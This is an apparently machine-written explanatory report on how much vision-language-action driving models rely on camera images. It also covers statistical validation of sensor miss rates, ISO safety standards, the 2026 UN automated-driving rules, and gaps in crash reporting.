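Tests of planned paths are often *open-loop*, meaning they compare the model's path with the one a human driver took in a recording, so the model never has to deal with the results of its own decisions. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives a simulated car, and each decision changes what the cameras capture next.

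He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested Impromptu-VLA, a model that receives one front image and a text description of the car's last three seconds of motion. In the open-loop test, removing the image raised the average error only from 31 to 33 centimetres. A car's recent motion is a good guide to its position over the next three seconds.

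In the closed-loop test, which used simulated near-collisions, the safety score fell by 14.6% without the image. In one scenario, the model slowed down for a stationary vehicle in its path when it had the image, but drove on when it did not. Visual input therefore does improve driving, though this model collided in 77% of scenarios even with clean images.

In some cases, degrading the image did more harm than removing it. Removing 90% of the picture's detail in each direction lowered the safety score by 31.5%. A blurred picture may mislead the model, while a missing one may make it rely on the car's recent motion. But part of the difference may be due to chance, because shuffling large blocks of the picture improved the score by 8%.

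Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested Alpamayo R1 in open loop on 1,996 recorded scenes. Its average error was 2.00 metres with clean images, compared with 6.32 metres for a program that assumed the car would continue in a straight line at constant speed. Dense artificial fog raised the error to 2.09 metres, and the strongest noise raised it to 2.30 metres.

The average changed little, but individual paths changed more. With the strongest noise, 71% of paths differed from the clean-image path by more than 5 metres on the researchers' measure, which they consider enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed. That is probably too pessimistic, because their measure appears to combine the differences at all 64 points of the path. Five metres would then correspond to a typical gap of about 0.6 metres per point (5/√64), which could still put a car over a lane marking.

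### Detecting an obstacle without braking for it

A model can also perceive an obstacle but fail to act on it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, placed stationary obstacles in front of a simulated car running Alpamayo 1.5, and 58.1% of its planned paths ran into them.

To find out whether the model had registered the obstacles, researchers trained a simple classifier on its internal image data. The classifier distinguished scenes with an obstacle from those without almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 where guessing scores 0.5. But in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model still produced paths that ran into it.

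The researchers then removed one input at a time. Removing the car's speed history changed the planned speed about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Steering depended much more on the images. Learning from recordings could plausibly cause this, because human drivers usually keep roughly the same speed from one moment to the next, while the direction of the next bend is visible only in the image.

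The explanations had little influence on speed either. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. An engineer who checked the explanations would have expected the car to stop.

Ordinary test drives rarely reveal this fault. In recorded scenes with stationary objects nearby, where the driver had no need to brake, only 2.5% of the model's paths touched the object. Recordings of human driving seldom show a car close to an obstacle and still moving fast, so open-loop tests contain few cases where the image and the speed history would lead to different actions.

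### Attempts at repair

The best-documented fix is training on corrupted images. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on DriveBench in which the organisers' baseline model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 43.5 and the winner scored 61.0. The winning team trained a different model on corrupted images, rebalanced the question types and combined several versions of the model by voting.

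Corruption training may not explain all of the 17.5-point gain, because the team changed so much at once. The winner also did worse than the baseline on multiple-choice perception questions in the final round, scoring 53.1% against 78.6%. The reported scores include no black-image test, so some of the improvement could come from better guessing.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard filters to clean up corrupted images before Alpamayo R1 processed them. The best filter reduced the change in the model's path by 0.7 metres out of about 22, which was not statistically significant. The filters helped when the corruption had changed the path a lot but made things worse when the change was small.

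Mammen and colleagues tried strengthening the parts of the image to which a model already gives the most weight. This raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on the theory questions by 7.4 points and Qwen3.5's accuracy on object questions in glare by 5.4 points, to about 35%, but it lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the object questions in every condition.

*Modality dropout* prepares a model for a missing sensor by removing one kind of input, such as all camera data, from a random share of the training examples. The object detector in *MambaFusion* (2026), which combines cameras and lidar, was trained with a dropout rate of 15%. It kept 87.9% of its detection score with no working cameras and 79.7% with no working lidar. Without figures for the same detector trained normally, it is unclear how much the dropout contributed.

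Removing an input from some training examples can backfire in a vision-language-action (VLA) model whose only inputs are images and text. If developers remove the images from 15% of the examples, the model gets more practice at planning without them, which is the behavior they want to prevent. Removing the speed history instead would force the model to rely more on the images.

*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026), a study of robot arms, suggests a way to choose which input to remove at each training step. Its software bases the next choice on a measurement of how much the model's action component draws on each kind of input. The dropout rate starts at zero, rises, and returns to zero, so the model finishes training with all inputs present.

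A *grounding reward* is a bonus in training for answers that match the relevant part of the image. *OmniDrive-R1* (2025) reports that its driving model did worse without this reward. For general-purpose models, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that rewarding grounded answers raised accuracy on all four versions of a test that models could not answer from the text alone. The improvement also carried over to a different set of questions.

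Cercola and colleagues changed how Alpamayo 1.5 generates its path, without retraining the model. At each step of generation, their program pushes the path away from the obstacle. The table shows the share of planned paths that hit an obstacle in their simulated scenes.

| Source of the obstacle's position | Test sites | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position from the simulator | Original | 58.1% | 14.5% |
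| Exact position from the simulator | New | 65.0% | 6.0% |
| Estimated from the model's own image data | New | 65.0% | 11.7% |

The last row is the most relevant to a real car, which has no simulator to tell it where the obstacle is. The estimate worked in similar-looking simulated scenes, but the researchers don't yet know how well it would work elsewhere.

### Models that do notice a bad image

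Many VLMs can recognise a corrupted image when asked. In DriveBench, Qwen2-VL 7B identified weather corruptions correctly 76.7% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 13B identified motion blur 79.8% of the time. They did much worse on data transmission errors, at 36% and 16%. In the RoboSense competition, the baseline scored 81.7% on naming the corruption, and the winner scored 100%.

Models also became more cautious when the question mentioned the corruption. Some replied that they could not determine an object's movement because the camera had failed. Their accuracy fell because the benchmark gives no credit for declining to answer. GPT-4o lost 13 points when the question mentioned darkness.

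A car could use this ability to detect degraded images by prompting the model about the image before prompting it for a driving decision. But the recognition scores were measured on corrupted images, so they don't show how often a model would report fog on a clear day.

Other tests suggest that stronger models use the general layout of an image but few of its details. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which asks about driving rules in different regions, the three stronger models lost 11 to 17 points when the image was removed but only 1 to 4 when it was blurred. The blur test alone could not have shown that these models used the image, because a model that ignored it would also lose little.

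*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that language-based planners were more stable than conventional ones when camera and lidar data were corrupted. This result has the same ambiguity, because the planners may have handled the corruption well or may have made little use of the sensor data even when it was intact.

Closed-loop results, including those from He and colleagues, provide some of the best evidence that images matter. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) used a VLM to reward good driving in training. The trained program completed 57% of test routes when the reward used front-camera images and 43% when it used a bird's-eye map of the scene. The 43% figure comes from a single training run, so part of the gap may be chance.

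### From research models to cars on sale

DriveBench tested chat-style models on questions about single moments. None of the models was steering a car, and newer ones have since replaced most of them. The later studies come closer to real driving, but they tested research models rather than the software of any car on sale, and they used artificial corruption and recorded or simulated roads.

A production system may perform better than these models, because carmakers can add radar, separate emergency braking and checks for blocked cameras. It could also perform worse on unfamiliar roads. In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the average error of a planner trained in Boston rose from 0.15 to 1.13 metres in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

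Carmakers could safely run blank-image controls on their own recordings, using scenes where the right action can't be inferred from the car's speed, such as a stopped vehicle just after a bend. If the planned path stayed the same with the front camera blanked, the image had no effect on it. If the path changed but the software neither slowed the car nor handed over to the driver, it would be using plans made without a working front camera as if they were normal.

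## Showing that sensor data is good enough for millions of cars

A blank-image test can reveal that a driving model does not use its camera, but a carmaker needs much more evidence before it puts a system into a million cars. Suppose the software fails to detect a blinded forward camera in one of every 10,000 cases. Engineers may never see this failure in testing, but if a million cars each drive into blinding conditions once a week, it will happen about 5,200 times a year.

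### Three standards for one camera

Carmakers mainly organise their evidence around three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. The strictest rating, D, has a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. A typical camera fault is a frozen image, where the sensor stops but the computer keeps receiving the last picture, which might show an empty road. Software can catch this within a fraction of a second by checking a counter that should increase by one with each new image.

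ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, low sun can wash out a camera's picture while every electronic check still passes. Engineers therefore look for "triggering conditions", such as a wet road that reflects the sun, and for foreseeable misuse, such as a driver ignoring a silent message. They also test for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of. Testing can make these rarer but can't prove that none remain.

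ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers software that learns from data. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) The specification requires the data to represent the conditions of use and be labelled accurately, and test examples to be kept separate from training examples. Suppose a carmaker trains a classifier on pictures that people have labelled "usable" or "blinded". Labellers who judge by general appearance may mark a hazy picture "usable" even if nobody could find a stopped car 100 metres ahead in it. Parking a car at that distance gives a better label, because testers can check whether the software detects it.

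*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) argues that the two older standards assume requirements are complete and well defined. An engineer can specify how a counter must advance, but not which combinations of pixel values mean "too much dust". None of the three documents sets a maximum miss rate for a blinded camera, so the carmaker has to choose a target and justify it.

### How many trials without a miss

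If a system misses with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, the limit is close to

p = 3/n

To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a carmaker needs 30,000 trials without a miss. Each miss raises the number of trials needed.

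| Misses during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

A system that meets the target can easily fail the test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it gets through 30,000 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a true miss rate of about 1 in 285,000.

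The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but if they all come from a single drive towards the setting sun, they are closer to one trial than to 30,000.

Finally, the trials have to resemble real use. If only 300 of the 30,000 take place in low sun, the overall limit on the miss rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the limit for low sun is 3/300, or 1 in 100. Software that missed 0.5% of low-sun cases, 50 times the target rate, would have a 22% chance of getting through those 300 trials without a miss. To get the same assurance for low sun, fog and dust separately, the carmaker needs 30,000 trials in each.

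Distance driven is a poor substitute for such trials. *Connected Dependability Cage* cites an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving may take 6.62 billion kilometres and produce 1.53 billion terabytes of data, or about 230 gigabytes per kilometre. Even if nobody died over that distance, the same formula would show only that fatal crashes happen less than once in 2.2 billion kilometres. Most of the driving would be in easy conditions and would provide little evidence about glare.

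A low miss rate also means little if the system warns all the time, and the European drowsiness test sets no limit on false alarms. UN experts are now working on driver-monitoring rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European suppliers' association CLEPA has told them it sees no need for a specificity requirement, which would limit false alarms. CLEPA does want cars to notify drivers when glasses, facial hair or something else degrades the monitoring.

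### Sensors that fail together

Adding a second sensor can reduce the number of trials needed, but multiplying the two sensors' miss rates gives the right combined rate only if their failures are independent. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If a tenth of each sensor's failures instead have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray, that cause alone makes both miss 1 obstacle in 10,000. Separate causes add less than 1 in a million, so the combined miss rate is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the independent figure.

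Testing the two sensors separately does not show how often both miss at the same time. If each sensor completes 3,000 trials without a miss, testers know only that each one misses less than once in 1,000 trials. To show directly that both miss together less than once in a million trials, they would need three million joint trials in which the sensors never both miss.

Carmakers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure. Dirt on a windshield can affect both cameras behind it, a power line fault can affect both sensors on that line, and two programs trained on the same recordings may fail in the same unfamiliar scene. Even if engineers eliminated every failure that affects only one sensor, the two sensors in the example above would still miss together in 1 case in 10,000.

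*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. It also notes that a car can lose its view of one region while its perception as a whole still works. A car with five radars may have only one that covers its lane 100 metres ahead.

### Covering the conditions of use

An operational design domain includes many combinations of conditions. Four levels of light, five kinds of weather, three road types and four speed ranges make 240 combinations, and testing each one 30,000 times would take 7.2 million trials. Carmakers therefore have to concentrate on the combinations they think are dangerous, and they can choose the wrong ones.

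The two BlueCruise crashes show such a gap in coverage, because both fell outside the test protocols that the NTSB reviewed. Moments before the Philadelphia crash, another car swerved around the stopped vehicles. Euro NCAP tests this situation, which it calls a cut-out, but only up to 56 mph and with a moving vehicle ahead. Euro NCAP had not run the test on the Mach-E.

### Simulated and injected faults

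Developers cannot test in 30,000 real dust storms, so they create bad input on purpose. They add artificial glare to recorded images, freeze the picture or cut the signal, and count how often the software detects the problem. A study in the journal *Vehicles*, cited as related safety work in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), validates automated driving by injecting weaknesses into its perception. NHTSA is studying augmented reality tests that blend virtual and physical objects, according to its March report to Congress (NHTSA, 2026).

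These methods test only the conditions the developer knows how to imitate. Artificial fog may lack the bright halo around oncoming headlights, and a detector trained on it may learn patterns specific to the simulation. Developers can check for this by comparing detection rates in real and artificial fog on the same stretch of road.

### Silent trials in customers' cars

Carmakers can also run new software in cars they have already sold without letting it steer or brake, which Tesla calls "shadow mode". The company compares the software's output with the driver's actions, another sensor's readings, or what becomes visible a moment later. For example, if the software reports an empty lane while the camera faces the sun, and a car becomes visible 40 metres ahead a second later when a bridge blocks the sun, the car was almost certainly there when the software missed it.

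Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained at a conference in June 2021 how the company had used shadow mode to prepare for removing radar. Cars saved video when one of 221 triggers fired, for example when radar and camera disagreed. Tesla labelled the clips, retrained the network and sent it back to the cars, repeating this cycle seven times.

A large fleet encounters rare events often. If each car approaches a stopped vehicle in glare once a year, a million cars will record 30,000 such approaches in 11 days, whereas 100 test cars would need 300 years. To estimate the miss rate, the carmaker needs a random sample as well as the clips selected by triggers, because triggers favour disagreements between sources and overlook cases where every source was wrong. New Teslas have no radar, so they can no longer be used to compare radar with camera. A large fleet can also have poor records,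 as Tesla's does, because the company has labelled its own crashes inconsistently.

NHTSA is researching a trip recorder for cars and trucks that would provide ground truth independent of the sensors under test, which silent trials usually lack.

### Checks on the road and ageing sensors

Some failures will reach customers despite all this testing, so the car also has to check itself as it drives. *Connected Dependability Cage* proposes running a function monitor and an anomaly monitor alongside the perception software, both looking for safety risks and drops in performance. These monitors need validation too, because they can also miss failures, such as 1 in every 100 events that blind the camera.

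Sensors also change over a car's life. Lenses get scratched, infrared lamps dim, and a new windshield can leave the camera at a slightly different angle. Software can correct for the angle during ordinary driving. On a straight road, the lane markings seem to meet at a point in the distance, and if that point is consistently too far left in the image, the camera is probably turned to the right. According to Tesla's owner's manuals, the cameras usually take 20 to 25 miles of driving to calibrate themselves.

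Recalibration can't repair a scratched lens. Old lenses also scatter more light, so a detector that recognises glare through a new lens may behave differently through an old one. Carmakers should therefore include worn cameras in their trials. NHTSA has published a study of how sensor degradation affects safety and is examining how planned maintenance could prevent failures in automated vehicles.

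### Consent and privacy

Testing a driver-facing camera requires images of drivers, and testing systems that detect sleepiness or illness requires data about drivers' bodies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify people. Companies usually ask for explicit consent for research recordings, and participants can later withdraw it. Withdrawals may shrink a test set, so repeating the same test may give a different result.

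EU vehicle law goes further for drowsiness and distraction warning systems, which may keep only the data they need, must delete it immediately after processing, and may not give third parties access to it. So a carmaker can't use European customers' cars to collect videos of sleepy drivers its system missed, the way Tesla collects clips of the road. It has to test on volunteers instead, and those tests are small. In the United States, by contrast, Ford receives gaze records from a random selection of its cars.

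People who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 30% of drivers consent, and the system misses 1% of sleepy episodes among them but 3% among everyone else. The carmaker would measure a miss rate of 1%, while the true rate across all drivers would be 2.4%. A larger sample of consenting drivers would not correct this error.

Fairness tests have a related problem. To check whether a camera works equally well for all skin tones and eye shapes, testers must record those features, which can reveal ethnic origin, another specially protected kind of data. The EU's AI Act allows limited use of such data to detect bias in high-risk systems, but most of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles.

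In *From Review to Design*, Khana, Shariff and colleagues (2026) conclude that the GDPR, the AI Act and guidance from the engineering association IEEE are not specific enough for in-car sensors. They propose consent settings that drivers can adjust, and software development that takes fairness into account. Adjustable consent would protect drivers better, but it could make the data sample less representative.

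Processing the images in the car and sending only counts, such as the number of drowsiness warnings per 1,000 hours, avoids much of the privacy risk. But without the images, nobody can check later whether the drivers were sleepy.

### The safety case

A *safety case* connects all this evidence to a claim. For the camera, the main claim might be that the car never continues without warning the driver when the visible distance is shorter than its stopping distance. This depends on three further claims: the software recognises at least 9,999 of 10,000 blinding events, the warning comes early enough, and drivers respond to it. Each claim needs evidence, such as the 30,000 trials or a study of reaction times. The structure helps reviewers find claims that lack evidence.

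*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes a life cycle in which developers derive the safety argument from the system's requirements. This could expose a missing test while there is still time to run it. However, the manufacturer writes the argument and selects the evidence. If its engineers never thought of dust, the argument can look complete and still be wrong about how the car performs on dusty roads.

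### What the UN adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems. Both are built around the safety case, but they have different legal effects.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members are expected to start their own process for putting it into national law, and can notify the UN if they decide they cannot. The law firm Sidley thought the United States almost certainly would not adopt it (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

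The other is Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The UN sent the regulation to members on 30 July. It counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (notice from the United Nations, 2026), so it was not yet in force in early December. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives a start date of January 2027, which fits this timetable.

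The rules set few numerical requirements for sensors. According to Sidley, the January draft of the global regulation requires a system to "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to its driving, but prescribes no sensor or miss rate. The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, including weather and lighting, and prove that its simulations are credible. It must also operate a safety management system with audits, store data on the system's performance, and monitor and report safety problems after sale. A co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

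Two proposals addressed questions that were still open during drafting. In April, the European Commission suggested guidance on how many tests of the handover to a human are enough. The guidance dropped statistical methods for choosing the sample size and encouraged manufacturers to justify their number (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). In June, another proposal would have required manufacturers to document the limits of each simulation tool and explain how the system uses redundancy and diversity when something fails (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

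Because the rules set no numerical limits, they can apply to cars with very different sensors, but authorities have no agreed basis for rejecting a safety case with 300 trials in low sun. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the texts the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Approval in Europe, the United States and China

The new UN texts do not cover partial automation, the type of system in Tesla's and Ford's cars. National and regional rules differ in who checks the evidence before sale.

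| | Partial automation (Level 2) | Automated driving (Level 3 and above) | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | UN Regulation 171 | EU rules from 2022; UN Regulation 185 pending | Approval authority |
| United States | No dedicated federal standard | No dedicated federal standard | Manufacturer certifies its own cars |
| China | Draft mandatory standard from 2025 | Mandatory standard, new types from July 2027 | Government approval |

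In the EU, an authority has to approve each vehicle type. For fully automated vehicles, the rules on EUR-Lex require it to check whether the safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios and whether the virtual tests are valid. They also require manufacturers to report data from cars in use. Regulation 171, on driver assistance, is more lenient about sensing. According to its text on EUR-Lex, a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to be in control at all times. A system must always meet some requirements but only has to "aim to" meet others. The World Forum adopted further amendments to the regulation in June 2026.

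In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. The law requires those standards to be specific and objective. Regulators can write such a test for braking at 62 mph behind a stopped car, but a rule on camera blindness would need fog or glare that any laboratory could reproduce. The three new rulemakings that NHTSA announced for automated vehicles in 2025 concern lights, wipers and defrosters, and gear selection in cars without manual controls.

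Developers may also send NHTSA voluntary safety self-assessments, but the agency doesn't evaluate them and many contain little meaningful information, according to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that NHTSA is considering guidance with chapters on safety cases, validation and data monitoring.

China is writing more detailed rules. Its standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). If the user of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must bring itself to a safe state and be able to change lanes to do so. The industry ministry said its standards build on the global regulation and strengthen user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

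In April 2025, the ministry told carmakers that they needed approval before using remote updates to test or improve driver assistance in cars already sold. Depending on how officials apply it, this requirement could also slow silent trials. That September, the ministry published a draft standard for partial automation that includes driver monitoring and tests on tracks and public roads.

### What crash reports leave out

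Once cars are on the road, crashes are the most direct evidence of failure. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report crashes in which partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, if the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a tow truck.

According to the NTSB, Tesla reported 2,439 such crashes up to December 2025, about 85% of the total. The next highest numbers were 99 and 60. Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each.

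Much of this difference comes from how carmakers learn of crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported from data its cars transmitted. Ford's cars do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed, and the company relies mostly on its insurance service programme, along with complaints, news reports and social media. It learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it.

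The NTSB's percentages imply that the other carmakers together reported about 430 crashes and found only a quarter of them through transmitted data. Excluding the crashes found this way, Tesla would have about 420 reports and the others about 320, so Tesla's share would fall from 85% to about 56%. The comparison is unfair to the other makers, because some of Tesla's excluded crashes would have come to light anyway, but it shows how strongly the totals depend on how carmakers learn of crashes.

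Distance driven matters as well. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 4 billion | 500 million |
| Actual crashes | 400 | 100 |
| Share the maker learns about | 95% | 10% |
| Reported crashes | 380 | 10 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 10 | 20 |

Maker A reports 38 times as many crashes as Maker B, yet its cars crash half as often per mile. Even the true crash rates would not rank the two makers fairly if one maker's system worked only on motorways and the other's also worked in towns.

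Comparing versions of the same model avoids part of this problem. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar cars that had only crash avoidance features. It did not find a lower crash rate with partial automation, but the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

A reported crash may also lack the sensor data needed to explain it. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, so the forward camera's images and the system's data were missing. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. The NTSB could not determine the cause of the recording failure. Another data stream had ended five and a half minutes before impact. The driver's gaze record survived because a separate module stored it.

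In the Philadelphia crash, the BlueCruise module worked but kept only two seconds of data from before the impact, with images of 120 by 160 pixels. Investigators could not determine from this how the car that swerved away had moved relative to the Ford. They also needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from its supplier.

EU rules require new cars to record the status of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for 30 seconds before a crash. The United States extended its required recording period from 5 to 20 seconds in 2024 but did not add data on automation, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to add it. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that new cars with partial automation notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and record whether the system was available and engaged, which alerts it gave and which faults occurred.

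Since 2017, the NTSB had also asked NHTSA to make carmakers report the miles driven with automation on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. The NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026 because NHTSA had not acted on it, and none of its new recommendations covers mileage reporting.
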